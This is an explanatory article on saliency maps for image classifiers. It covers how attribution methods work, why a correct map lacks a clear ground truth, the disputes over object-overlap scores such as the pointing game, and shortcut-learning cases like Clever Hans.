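# Judging saliency maps: the missing ground truth for visual explanations and the disputed evidence on user trust

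## What a saliency map is and what there is to check

A saliency map is a picture that gives each pixel or region of an image a score for its importance to the output of an AI model. Software usually lays the scores over the original image as colours, often red for high and blue for low, so the maps also go by the name of heatmaps, or attribution maps. An attribution method is a procedure that produces them. (Vision scientists use "saliency map" in an older sense too, for a map of where people's eyes go first. That is a separate subject.)

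People want saliency maps because image models are opaque. A network may contain many millions of adjustable numbers, and reading them does not explain why a particular photograph got a particular label. A saliency map is meant to give a short answer by marking the parts of the image that mattered. There are many ways to compute one. Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026), in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, counted 32 explanation methods in the sixteen image benchmarks they reviewed, and saliency maps were the most common kind.

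### The classifier and its score

An image classifier takes in the pixels of an image and returns one number for each class on a fixed list. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs behind much of this research, has a standard list of 1,000 classes. The number for class $c$ and image $I$ is the class score, $S_c(I)$, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

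$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{c'} \exp S_{c'}}$$

Suppose a classifier with only three classes gives a photograph a score of 5 for "baseball bat", 3 for "baseball glove" and 1 for "tennis racket". The probabilities are then 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. If the score for "baseball glove" falls, the probability of "baseball bat" rises even though its own score stays the same. For that reason Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with the raw scores, and many later methods do the same.

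Early work on saliency maps centred on one type of classifier, the convolutional network, which passes an image through a series of layers, each with a set of small learned filters. Every filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs in the image. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) found that filters in the second layer of one such network responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, while some in the fourth responded to dogs' faces and birds' legs. Feature maps from later layers are coarser, but each position in them still corresponds to a region of the image.

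### Three ways to compute a map

Most attribution methods belong to one of three families, which work with gradients, with feature maps, or with changes to the image itself.

The gradient family is easiest to understand from a classifier so simple that its score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$. The size of each weight is then the importance of its pixel. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but in the close neighbourhood of one image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels:

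$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Simonyan and colleagues set each pixel's brightness to the absolute size of its derivative, taking the largest of the three values where the image had three colour channels. A single backward pass through the network, the same computation used in training, yields all the derivatives. The map shows where a tiny change would move the score most, which is not the same as where the score came from. If the network responds so strongly to a bat that small changes to it make no difference, the bat stays dark on the map. Integrated Gradients, a later gradient method, addresses this problem by adding up gradients along a path from a neutral image, often a black one, to the real image. Plain gradient maps also tend to be noisy, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) warns.

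Class activation maps start from the feature maps of a late layer, usually the last convolutional one. The best-known version is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced. Write $A^k$ for the $k$-th feature map, $Z$ for its number of cells and $y^c$ for the class score. The method first averages the gradient of the score over each feature map, which gives that map a weight, and then adds up the weighted feature maps:

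$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so only evidence for the class remains. An earlier method, CAM, worked only on networks of one design because it read the weights directly from the final layer. Grad-CAM works on any convolutional network without retraining, but its maps are coarse. For VGG-16, a standard network of the time, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches to the size of the photograph. The resulting smooth blob can easily cover a bat, the hands around it and part of a sleeve.

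Perturbation methods leave the inside of the network alone. They change the image and record what happens to the output. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and noted the probability of the correct class at each position. In terms of scores, the importance of a region $r$ is

$$M(r) = S_c(I) - S_c(I \text{ with } r \text{ covered}).$$

One of their photographs showed a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. Covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and with the ball still in view, the top label became "tennis ball". LIME, another method in this family, hides many random combinations of regions and fits a simple linear model to the outputs.

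Covering parts of an image is appealing because it is an experiment on the model, but it has drawbacks. The network must run again for every position of the square, or 65 times for a grid of 8 by 8 cells (once for each cell and once for the intact image). The network may also react to the square, since it is new content. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that fills the square with random pixel values to reduce this risk. A region can also matter yet score nothing if another part of the image carries the same information. For example, if an image shows two bats, covering one may hardly change the network's score.

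The families measure different things, so they produce different maps for the same photograph and model. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion maps, which are made with a sliding patch, on 2,510 images. The rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 would mean that both put the regions in the same order. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method, had a correlation of 0.168 with the occlusion maps.

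### Where the maps are in use in 2026

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues note that convolutional networks remain common because they take little compute to run and are good at many vision tasks. Saliency maps are still commonly used with these networks, and researchers have also applied them to vision transformers, which split an image into patches and pass information between every pair of patches.

Much of this work is in medicine. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) lists radiology uses of Grad-CAM, including chest X-rays and brain scans. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (Asare, November 2026) applied five attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and LIME, to brain-scan classifiers that included convolutional networks, vision transformers and larger pretrained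 models. Pathologists who examine tissue by computer encounter the maps mostly in research. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes plain gradient maps as generally insufficient on their own for reporting on patients, because they are unstable and lack quantitative validation.

The newest application is to vision-language models, which answer free-form questions about an image. These models have no fixed list of classes, so a map has to explain an answer in words, and that answer may depend on the wording of the question as well as on the image. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) ranks pieces of the image and the prompt together, and reports that such joint rankings can understate the image's role. Maps can also be drawn easily from attention weights, which record how strongly the network draws on each position as it computes, but *AnswerMap* (2026)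 argues that nothing directly ties an attention weight to the final answer. Its own method, which is closer to perturbation, cuts the image into horizontal and vertical strips, shows the model each strip alone, and records the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the queried thing is in the strip. Multiplying the row and column probabilities gives the map. The method needs only output probabilities, so it also runs on OpenAI's GPT-6-sol through the company's API, where outsiders have no access to gradients.

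### Three questions about one photograph

A photograph shows a baseball player at the plate, holding a bat, with a glove also in view. A classifier labels it "baseball bat", and a saliency map comes with the label. This example, adapted from *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022), raises three questions that people often conflate when they discuss saliency maps.

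Anyone who can see the bat can check the label without the map, but a correct label doesn't show how the model reached it. If bats in the training photographs nearly always appear with a hitter and a glove, a model can recognise "baseball bat" from those instead, and Kim and colleagues point out that it may still reach high accuracy. Real models do rely on context in this way. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, describe a model whose prediction for "tennis racket" changed 63% of the time when they hid the people in the picture. *UNBOX* (2026) found that in ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, general signs of outdoor sport drove the class "baseball player" more than anything specific to baseball, which led to confusion with football (soccer).

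Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model depends on. The ground truth for judging it is the set of features the model in fact depended on for this output, which is different from the correct label. Plausibility is how reasonable the map looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to keep faithfulness and plausibility apart. Suppose the model depends on the hitter and the glove in the photograph. A map with a neat red patch on the bat is then plausible but unfaithful. A map that marks the hitter and the glove and leaves the bat dark is faithful, though most people would call it a bad map. If the model depended on the bat instead, the same red patch would be faithful, so nobody can tell whether a map is faithful just by looking at it.

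A saliency map can look odd and still be useful. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures from an image search engine, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced set of test images. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, so the network had learned to sort by gender. With more female doctors and male nurses in the training set, accuracy rose to 90%. The improvement is good evidence that the maps had correctly shown what the network relied on. A reviewer who rejected them for not highlighting the stethoscope would have missed the gender bias.

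When an accurate model produces a map that looks wrong, it is often unclear whether the problem lies in the map or the model. The classifiers in Asare's benchmark were about 95% accurate, yet their maps overlapped poorly with the tumours that experts had outlined. The models may have depended on something other than the tumour, or the maps may have been inaccurate. The overlap cannot distinguish between these explanations unless one makes the proxy assumption that an accurate model depends on the labelled object itself.

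We can also check whether a saliency map helps the person who sees it. Trust is a person's attitude towards the model, and reliance is the behaviour of following its output. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) recommends measuring trust with questionnaires and reliance by what people do. More reliance is not always better. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reserves the term "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell right outputs from wrong ones and act accordingly, and uses "over-reliance" when people accept a wrong one. For example, a picture archivist checking the labels of sports photographs might come across a spectator with a furled umbrella that the classifier has labelled "baseball bat". A red patch on the umbrella might show her the mistake at once, or it might reassure her that the model had found something long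 and thin in the right sort of place.

Helping users does not show that a map is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heatmap highlights random meaningful words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, although the heatmap contains no information about which words the classifier used. A faithful map can also lead users to worse decisions. If the archivist sees a perfectly faithful map of the baseball photograph, with the hitter and the glove in red and the bat dark, she may well reject a correct label.

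## Deciding what a correct map would have to show

Nobody can determine the ground truth for a saliency map by looking at the photograph, because an outline of the bat doesn't show how the network used it. In *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) argue that a true explanation of a network is, strictly speaking, impossible to annotate. Test sets with supposed ground-truth explanations rest on the assumption that the network ignores whatever people consider irrelevant.

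For some years researchers mostly judged the maps by eye. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) traces this habit through the best-known gradient methods, up to SmoothGrad (2017), which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad's inventors said they relied on visual comparison because no ground truth existed.

The more basic difficulty is that "important" has several meanings, which lead to different answers even for a model simple enough to describe in one line. Lack of access is only part of the problem, since anyone who has the network can run it on any image.

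### Two cues and three answers

Suppose a model checks a photograph for two cues, a bat and a hitter, and outputs 1 if it finds at least one and 0 otherwise. The photograph shows both, so the output is 1. How important was each cue?

One approach is to remove a cue and see how the output changes. Removing either the bat or the hitter leaves the output at 1, because the other cue is enough on its own, so both have an importance of 0. Another approach is to add a single cue to a blank image. Either cue raises the output from 0 to 1, so both have an importance of 1.

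Shapley values are a compromise between the two. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to share out the winnings of a team. They average the effect of a cue over every order in which the cues could arrive. If the bat arrives first, the output rises by 1, and if it arrives after the hitter, nothing changes, so the bat gets 1/2. The hitter also gets 1/2. For a set $N$ of $n$ cues, the value of cue $i$ is

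$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the cues in $S$ are present, and the fraction is the share of arrival orders in which exactly those cues come before $i$.

Another model might output 1 only when both cues are present. Removing either cue from the photograph changes the output to 0, but adding just one to a blank image leaves the output at 0.

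| Importance of (bat, hitter) | Either cue is enough | Both cues are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one cue from the photograph | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Add one cue to a blank image | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Shapley values | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |

Every entry is correct as arithmetic. Occlusion maps use removal, which is why a photograph with two bats can leave both of them dark.

Shapley values have the best claim to be the fair answer. They always add up to the difference between the output for the full image and the output for the blank one, which is 1 here, whereas the removal effects in the table add up to 0 or 2. They are also the only scores that satisfy a short list of such requirements, so Zhang and colleagues treat them as the ground truth when measuring the errors of other methods. But because Shapley values are averages, they don't show whether the label would survive without the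 bat. In the table, one model keeps the label when the bat is covered and the other loses it, yet their Shapley values are identical.

Shapley values also take a lot of computation. A grid of 14 by 14 cells has $2^{196}$ subsets, or about $10^{59}$, so software has to estimate the values from a sample of them.

### What counts as absent

All three approaches need an image in which a cue is missing, but no pixel value means "missing". Software has to fill the gap with a substitute, called the baseline, such as black, grey, a blur or the average colour. Zhang and colleagues used the average pixel value over a set of images. Integrated Gradients starts from a neutral image, which is also a baseline.

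The choice of baseline can even change the sign of a score. If the model's output is a weighted sum of pixel values, Integrated Gradients gives pixel $j$ the score $w_j(x_j - x'_j)$, where $w_j$ is its weight, $x_j$ its brightness and $x'_j$ the brightness of the baseline. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a dark pixel with a brightness of 0.2 and a weight of 1 scores 0.2 against a black baseline, −0.8 against a white one and 0 against a dark grey of 0.2. In a deep network the formula is more complicated but still contains the factor $(x_j - x'_j)$, so with a black baseline every fully black pixel scores 0, even if the network uses it to recognise a black bat.

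Each of these scores compares the photograph with a different alternative, and nothing in the model determines which alternative is right, so none of the scores is a mistake.

### Why this class, or why this class rather than that one

Someone who has settled how to remove a cue and what to replace it with must still choose which number the map should explain. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, sort the options along two axes. The reference frame separates "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", and the granularity separates "Why husky?" from "Why dog?". A method answers a contrastive question by explaining the difference between two class scores, and a question about a group by explaining the sum of the scores in the group.

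The scores from the baseball photograph illustrate the difference. They were 5 for "baseball bat", 3 for "baseball glove" and 1 for "tennis racket". Suppose each score is the sum of contributions from two regions. The surroundings (the hitter and the glove) add 3 to "baseball bat", 3 to "baseball glove" and 1 to "tennis racket". The bat adds 2 to "baseball bat" and nothing to the others.

| Question | Number to explain | Surroundings | Bat |
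|---|---|---|---|
| Why "baseball bat"? | $S_{bat}$ | 3 | 2 |
| Why "baseball bat" rather than "baseball glove"? | $S_{bat} - S_{glove}$ | 0 | 2 |
| Why "baseball bat" rather than "tennis racket"? | $S_{bat} - S_{racket}$ | 2 | 2 |
| Why baseball equipment of some kind? | $S_{bat} + S_{glove}$ | 6 | 2 |

So for one photograph and one model, the surroundings can be more important than the bat, exactly as important, or irrelevant. A map of the softmax probability would give yet another result. A person who sees only the coloured overlay cannot tell which kind of importance it shows.

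Most methods can be adapted to these questions with little work. For the contrastive version of Grad-CAM, Elisha and colleagues take the gradient of the difference between two scores and leave out the ReLU, so evidence for the rival class stays visible. They tested adapted methods on four networks and three photograph collections, using a separate measure of faithfulness for each of four types of question. The ranking hardly depended on the question. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a method that combines gradients from several layers came first on all four measures and Integrated Gradients came last. The question therefore seems to affect what a map shows more than it affects the choice of method. The measures work by blacking out the marked pixels, so they assume the removal sense of "important", although the trends stayed the same when the researchers used blur or noise instead.

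### Used by the model, or informative about the class

So far the question has been how the output responds to the image. Many people who look at a saliency map instead want to know which parts of the image carry information about the class. A good model can also depend on parts that carry no such information.

Imagine a model that has to tell white baseballs from grey practice balls by their brightness. Let $z$ be 1 for a white ball and −1 for a grey one, and let $\eta$ be the strength of the light. The patch of the image that shows the ball has brightness $x_1 = z + \eta$. A patch of bare wall has brightness $x_2 = \eta$. In strong light, with $\eta = 3$, a white ball reads 4 and a grey one reads 2. In dim light, with $\eta = 0$, a white ball reads only 1, which is darker than the grey ball was before. The ball patch alone is therefore unreliable. The best model subtracts the wall:

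$$x_1 - x_2 = z + \eta - \eta = z.$$

This model is always right. It depends on the wall as heavily as on the ball, yet the wall alone gives no information about which ball is in the picture, because the light is unrelated to the type of ball. Statisticians call a feature like the wall a suppressor. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) uses the same equations, following earlier work by Haufe. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists lighting, weather and objects that block the view as possible suppressors in real images.

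Should a correct map mark the wall? If someone brightens the wall in an image editor, the model's output changes, which is a good reason to mark it. On the other hand, a viewer who sees a red patch on the wall may well conclude that a certain kind of wall goes with white balls. Haufe and colleagues want to rule that out. They propose the statistical association property, under which a method may give a feature non-zero importance only if the feature is statistically associated with the class:

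$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y,$$

where $e_j$ is the importance of feature $j$ and $y$ the correct class. In their view a method needs this property if people are to use it for checking a model against expert knowledge or for making scientific discoveries.

The meaning of "depends on" is also less clear than it sounds. Turning up the lamp in the room brightens the ball and wall together and leaves the output unchanged. The output changes only if the wall is edited by itself. Whether the model depends on the wall is therefore partly a matter of which changes one considers.

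Wilming and colleagues worked out algebraically what popular methods do with such data. In their version both features contain random noise, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation of $c$, and the best classifier gives the two features weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

With $c = 0.8$ and $s_1$ three times $s_2$, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times the size of the informative feature's, so looking only at the top-ranked features would not exclude the suppressor. Wilming and colleagues found that plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP (a family of methods that approximate Shapley values) all assign importance to the suppressor when the noise is correlated. An earlier experiment by the same group, with 64 features instead of two, gave similar results for most of the methods it tested.

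The few methods that gave the suppressor exactly zero all use the statistics of the data as well as the model. One of them, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. For the wall this is $\mathrm{Cov}(\eta, z) = 0$, and for the ball it is $\mathrm{Cov}(z + \eta, z) = 1$, if the two kinds of ball are equally common. Brain researchers already use this correction. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* reports the covariance between each brain connection and the predicted score instead of the model's weights. Wilming and colleagues' algebra covers only a linear model with two features, though Haufe and colleagues point to newer variants of Pattern for non-linear models.

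Gradients, LIME and SHAP are faithful to the model when they highlight the wall, because the model depended on it. But the results show that viewers cannot tell from these maps which features are informative. Haufe and colleagues accept that different people need different things from a map. A developer who wants to know which inputs she can safely drop needs to see the wall. An auditor has a harder task, because a hiring model that gives weight to an applicant's sex may be exploiting that information or removing the influence of sex from some other feature, and a map of what the model uses looks the same in both cases.

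### A limit on what some maps can reveal

A large class of methods cannot reliably show even whether the score would go up or down if a patch were slightly brighter, a modest question that might have avoided these puzzles. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), published in PNAS in 2024.

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output for the image and the average output for the baseline. It is linear, in the sense used here, if it scores each feature separately whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features. Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.

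A case with a single feature gives the idea. Let $t$ be the brightness of one patch, on a scale from 0 to 2, with $t = 1$ in the photograph and $t = 0$ in the black baseline. Completeness then fixes the importance of the patch at $f(1) - f(0)$. Consider three models, all with $f(0) = 0$ and $f(1) = 1$:

- The output of one model climbs steadily with $t$.
- Another model's output climbs to 1.5 at the halfway point and is on its way down again when it passes $t = 1$.
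- The output of the last model reaches 1 at the halfway point and stays there.

The patch has an importance of 1 in every case, but making it slightly brighter raises the first output, lowers the second and does not change the third. The importance depends on the model's output at the baseline, which is far from the photograph. A flexible model can produce almost any output there without changing its behaviour near the photograph.

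The general statement takes the form of a test. Someone picks two possible behaviours of the model near the image, such as "rises" and "falls", and tries to tell from the importance scores which one is true. Let the specificity be the probability of correctly accepting the first behaviour, and the sensitivity the probability of correctly detecting the second, each for the least favourable model. Then, for every possible way of reading the scores,

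$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, which is already the best the inequality allows. The theorem also requires the baseline to lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood under study, as a black image normally does. Finally, the class of possible models must include functions made of a few straight pieces, like those in the example, and ordinary neural networks easily satisfy this condition.

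The theorem is a worst-case result. Without further knowledge of the model, Integrated Gradients scores carry no guarantee, though they may not mislead on every trained network. The theorem does not apply to plain gradients, which give the correct answer if the change in brightness is small enough. It also does not cover Grad-CAM, whose scores need not sum to any particular total, but this is not evidence in Grad-CAM's favour.

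Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments to see whether the methods do better on real networks than in the worst case. They trained convolutional networks on three standard collections of small images and tested whether the methods could be used to predict if increasing a pixel's value would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the pixel at all. SHAP, Integrated Gradients, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all performed close to random guessing. On tabular data, where the models were simpler, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. The choice of baseline visibly affected the results for Integrated Gradients, and users had no way to know in advance which baseline to pick. The image results concern single pixels, but people rarely read a saliency map one pixel at a time, and the experiments do not show how well the methods do on whole regions such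 as a bat.

### When methods disagree

These ambiguities show up as conflicting maps when people use several methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly worked with explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most counted it as a disagreement when the top features differed, came in a different order, or pushed the prediction in different directions. Almost none compared the raw numbers, because the methods use different scales.

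The researchers then measured agreement on 1,449 photographs, using the network ResNet-18. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, agreed closely about which segments of a photograph mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. For Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, the correlation was 0.001. This contrast is probably less dramatic than it looks, because LIME and KernelSHAP are similar methods and both scored a small number of predefined segments. A ranking of every pixel includes many pixels of almost no importance, whose order may be mostly noise.

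In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues asked people how they resolved such conflicts at work. In their summary, they report that 86% used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know what to do. That figure comes from 14 people. Seven had personal rules, such as picking a favourite method; five had no solution; and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was. When the participants had to choose between two conflicting explanations of a prediction about criminal reoffending, a common reason for their choice was plausibility, meaning that one explanation matched their intuition better.

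Disagreement does not prove that any of the methods is wrong. For the model that needs only one cue, removal gives (0, 0) and addition gives (1, 1), and both are accurate. Agreement does not prove that the methods are right either, since gradients, LIME and SHAP all credit the wall in the baseball example and would all mislead a viewer who wanted to know what distinguishes the two kinds of ball. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. Such training may spare users some confusion, but it cannot show that the explanations are right.

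### Correct relative to a question

A saliency map can still be correct as the answer to a stated question. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to define the problem formally before designing a method for it. Based on their theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend that users decide exactly what they want to know and then query the model directly.

This reply resolves much of the problem. "How much does the score for 'baseball bat' fall if average-coloured pixels replace the bat?" has a definite answer, which we can get by running the network twice. Asking about "baseball bat" as opposed to "baseball glove" gives another definite answer, which doesn't conflict with the first. This also resolves the puzzle of the two cues, because each row of the table is the answer to a different question.

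But the question must be defined independently of the method. If the question is only what the procedure outputs, any map is correct, and Haufe and colleagues complain that much of the field is in roughly this position. LIME's inventors, for example, never said which features it should highlight, so "important" came to mean whatever the algorithm highlighted.

Even a clearly defined question can take too much computation to answer. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs of a model are enough to determine with high reliability whether its output is sensitive to small changes in ten pixels, provided the output cannot change too abruptly. In the worst case, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, which rules out the same check for a whole photograph.

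Other questions, such as whether a marked region is informative or a suppressor, cannot be settled by any amount of querying the network. If the two patches share the same light, the weights 1 and −1 remove the lighting. If the patches were independent and each carried its own information about the ball, the same weights would combine two pieces of evidence. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the images were produced.

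Even a precise question may not be the one the viewer has in mind. Chaszczewicz concludes from the history of these methods that none works as an explainer for every task. The archivist checking sports photographs wants to know whether the label is right. A map can correctly show how the score would change if grey pixels covered the umbrella, but she still has to work out what that implies for the label.

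## Scoring a map by whether it marks the object

Because saliency maps have no ground truth, researchers often compare them with something people can draw, the outline of the labelled object, such as a bat. They can then check whether a map marks the object, whichever attribution method produced it. The comparison takes little extra work because several large photograph collections already include boxes or outlines around their objects.

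### From outline to score

An annotator draws a box or an exact outline around the object. Software computes a saliency map for the object's class, and a scoring rule compares the map with the annotation. The common rules differ in how much of the map they use.

The pointing game uses only the highest point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced it. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who treated Shapley values as the ground truth.) If the highest point lies on an object of the right class, the map scores a hit, and otherwise a miss:

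$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\#\text{hits}}{\#\text{hits} + \#\text{misses}}$$

The team computed this for each class and averaged the results. They allowed a 15-pixel margin around each object because some maps were too coarse for a stricter test. They gave every method the correct label, so the network's classification errors did not count.

Intersection over union, or IoU, takes account of size and shape. A threshold first turns the map into a marked area $M$. If $B$ is the area inside the box or outline, then

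$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap B|}{|M \cup B|},$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the areas do not touch.

The energy-based pointing game, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, proposed, needs no threshold. It is the share of the map's total that falls inside the box, where $L_{ij}$ is the map's value at pixel $(i,j)$:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in B} L_{ij}}{\sum_{(i,j)} L_{ij}}$$

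Suppose a photograph is divided into 100 cells and the box around the bat covers 10 of them. A map gives one cell in the box a value of 10, seven others in the box 2 each, twelve cells outside it 1 each, and the rest 0. The map scores a hit in the pointing game. Its energy score is 24/36, or 0.67. Its IoU is 8/22, or 0.36, if every cell above 0 counts as marked, but 8/10, or 0.80, if only cells above 1 count.

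These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Zhang and colleagues ran the pointing game on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday photographs, and found that always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5%. On the GoogleNet network, plain gradients scored 79.3% and the team's best method scored 85.1%. One method, on another network, scored 68.1%, less than always pointing at the centre. The team therefore also reported results for a harder subset, in which the objects filled less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other kind of object was present. On this subset, always pointing at the centre scored 42.6%, gradients 61.4% and the best method 72.3%.

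Other researchers made the pointing game stricter. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) counts every point above a threshold, after earlier work had found the original too forgiving. Selvaraju and colleagues computed a map for each of the network's top five classes and counted a class as rejected if its map never rose above a threshold, so a method could no longer do well by pointing at something for every class. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% on this version.

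The scoring rules can rank methods in opposite orders. The contrastive method that won Zhang and colleagues' pointing game subtracts the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant", and it tends to mark only the most distinctive part of an object. When the team drew boxes around the marked areas and required an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box, this method failed on 57.0% of images, compared with 38.7% for its non-contrastive version. *G-CAME* (2023) reports a similar disagreement between scores for D-RISE, a perturbation method for object detectors. The highest point of D-RISE's maps fell in the right box 86% of the time, but only 18.4% of the maps' energy did. In other comparisons, the energy scores barely differ. *IS-CAM* (2020) tested six relatives of CAM on the network VGG-16, and all six scored between 42.4% and 43.2%.

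### The proxy assumption as an argument

As a test of localization, these scores need no further justification. Someone who wants to find objects in photographs without training a detector should prefer the method with the highest score. Many researchers also read the scores as evidence about explanations, however. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) considers it reasonable to expect that "a dependable explanation map overlaps with a target object". Written out, the reasoning is as follows:

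1. The model is accurate.
2. An accurate model depends on the labelled object.
3. A correct map marks what the model depends on.
4. Therefore, a correct map marks the object.

Anyone can check the model's accuracy on test images, and the third premise only restates the definition of faithfulness, so the argument depends on the second premise, the proxy assumption. That assumption has to hold for each image. A model that is right 95% of the time may rely on the bat in one photograph and on the hitter in the next.

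Suppose a model labels 100 photographs correctly, relying on the object in 70 and on the background in the other 30. The table compares three sets of maps for these photographs. One is perfectly faithful to the model. Another comes from an object detector that finds the labelled object and ignores the model. The third, a poor set, marks the background in 30 of the 70 photographs where the model used the object, and the object in all 30 where it used the background.

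| Map | Hits where the model used the object (of 70) | Hits where it used the background (of 30) | Pointing game score | Photographs where the map is right about the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful map | 70 | 0 | 70 | 100 |
| Object detector | 70 | 30 | 100 | 70 |
| Poor map | 40 | 30 | 70 | 40 |

The object detector has the highest score by 30 points, though it contains no information about the model. The faithful map gets the same score as a map that is wrong about the model in 60 of 100 photographs.

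Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, describe a more extreme case. X-ray technicians often place a small "L" or "R" on the image to show the patient's left or right side. In their hypothetical collection, every image with a fracture has an "R", every other image has an "L", and the network uses only the letters. A method that always highlights the letter explains the network perfectly but never marks a fracture, so it scores worse than a method that highlights bones at random and occasionally hits one.

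Zhang and colleagues' own examples show how easily the two readings get confused. They list as a typical failure a map that marked the tap when they had asked about the sink, and they attribute the error to taps and sinks usually appearing together. But if the network learned to recognise sinks by their taps, the map was correct. Elsewhere in the same paper, a map for "father" mostly marks the child in a family photograph. There they treat the map as accurate and infer that the classifier's concept of a father is closely tied to the presence of a child.

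### Accurate models that depend on something else

A shortcut is a cue that works in the training data but has nothing to do with the intended task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) equates shortcuts with "Clever Hans" behaviour, named after a horse that appeared to understand human language but took its cues from the questioner's face. Hans could not answer when he could not see the face.

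The best-known case in image recognition also involves horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a deep neural network with an older type of model, a Fisher vector classifier. Both were highly accurate on the horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, the collection that Zhang and colleagues used for the pointing game. The researchers made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the model and divides it among the inputs at each step. The neural network's maps marked the horse and rider, but some of the Fisher vector classifier's maps marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source tag that nobody had noticed in years of using the collection.

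Lapuschkin and colleagues then checked the maps by editing the images. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" decision but left the neural network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence than the maps alone, and they confirm that the maps were faithful on this point, even though the pointing game would have counted each of them as a miss.

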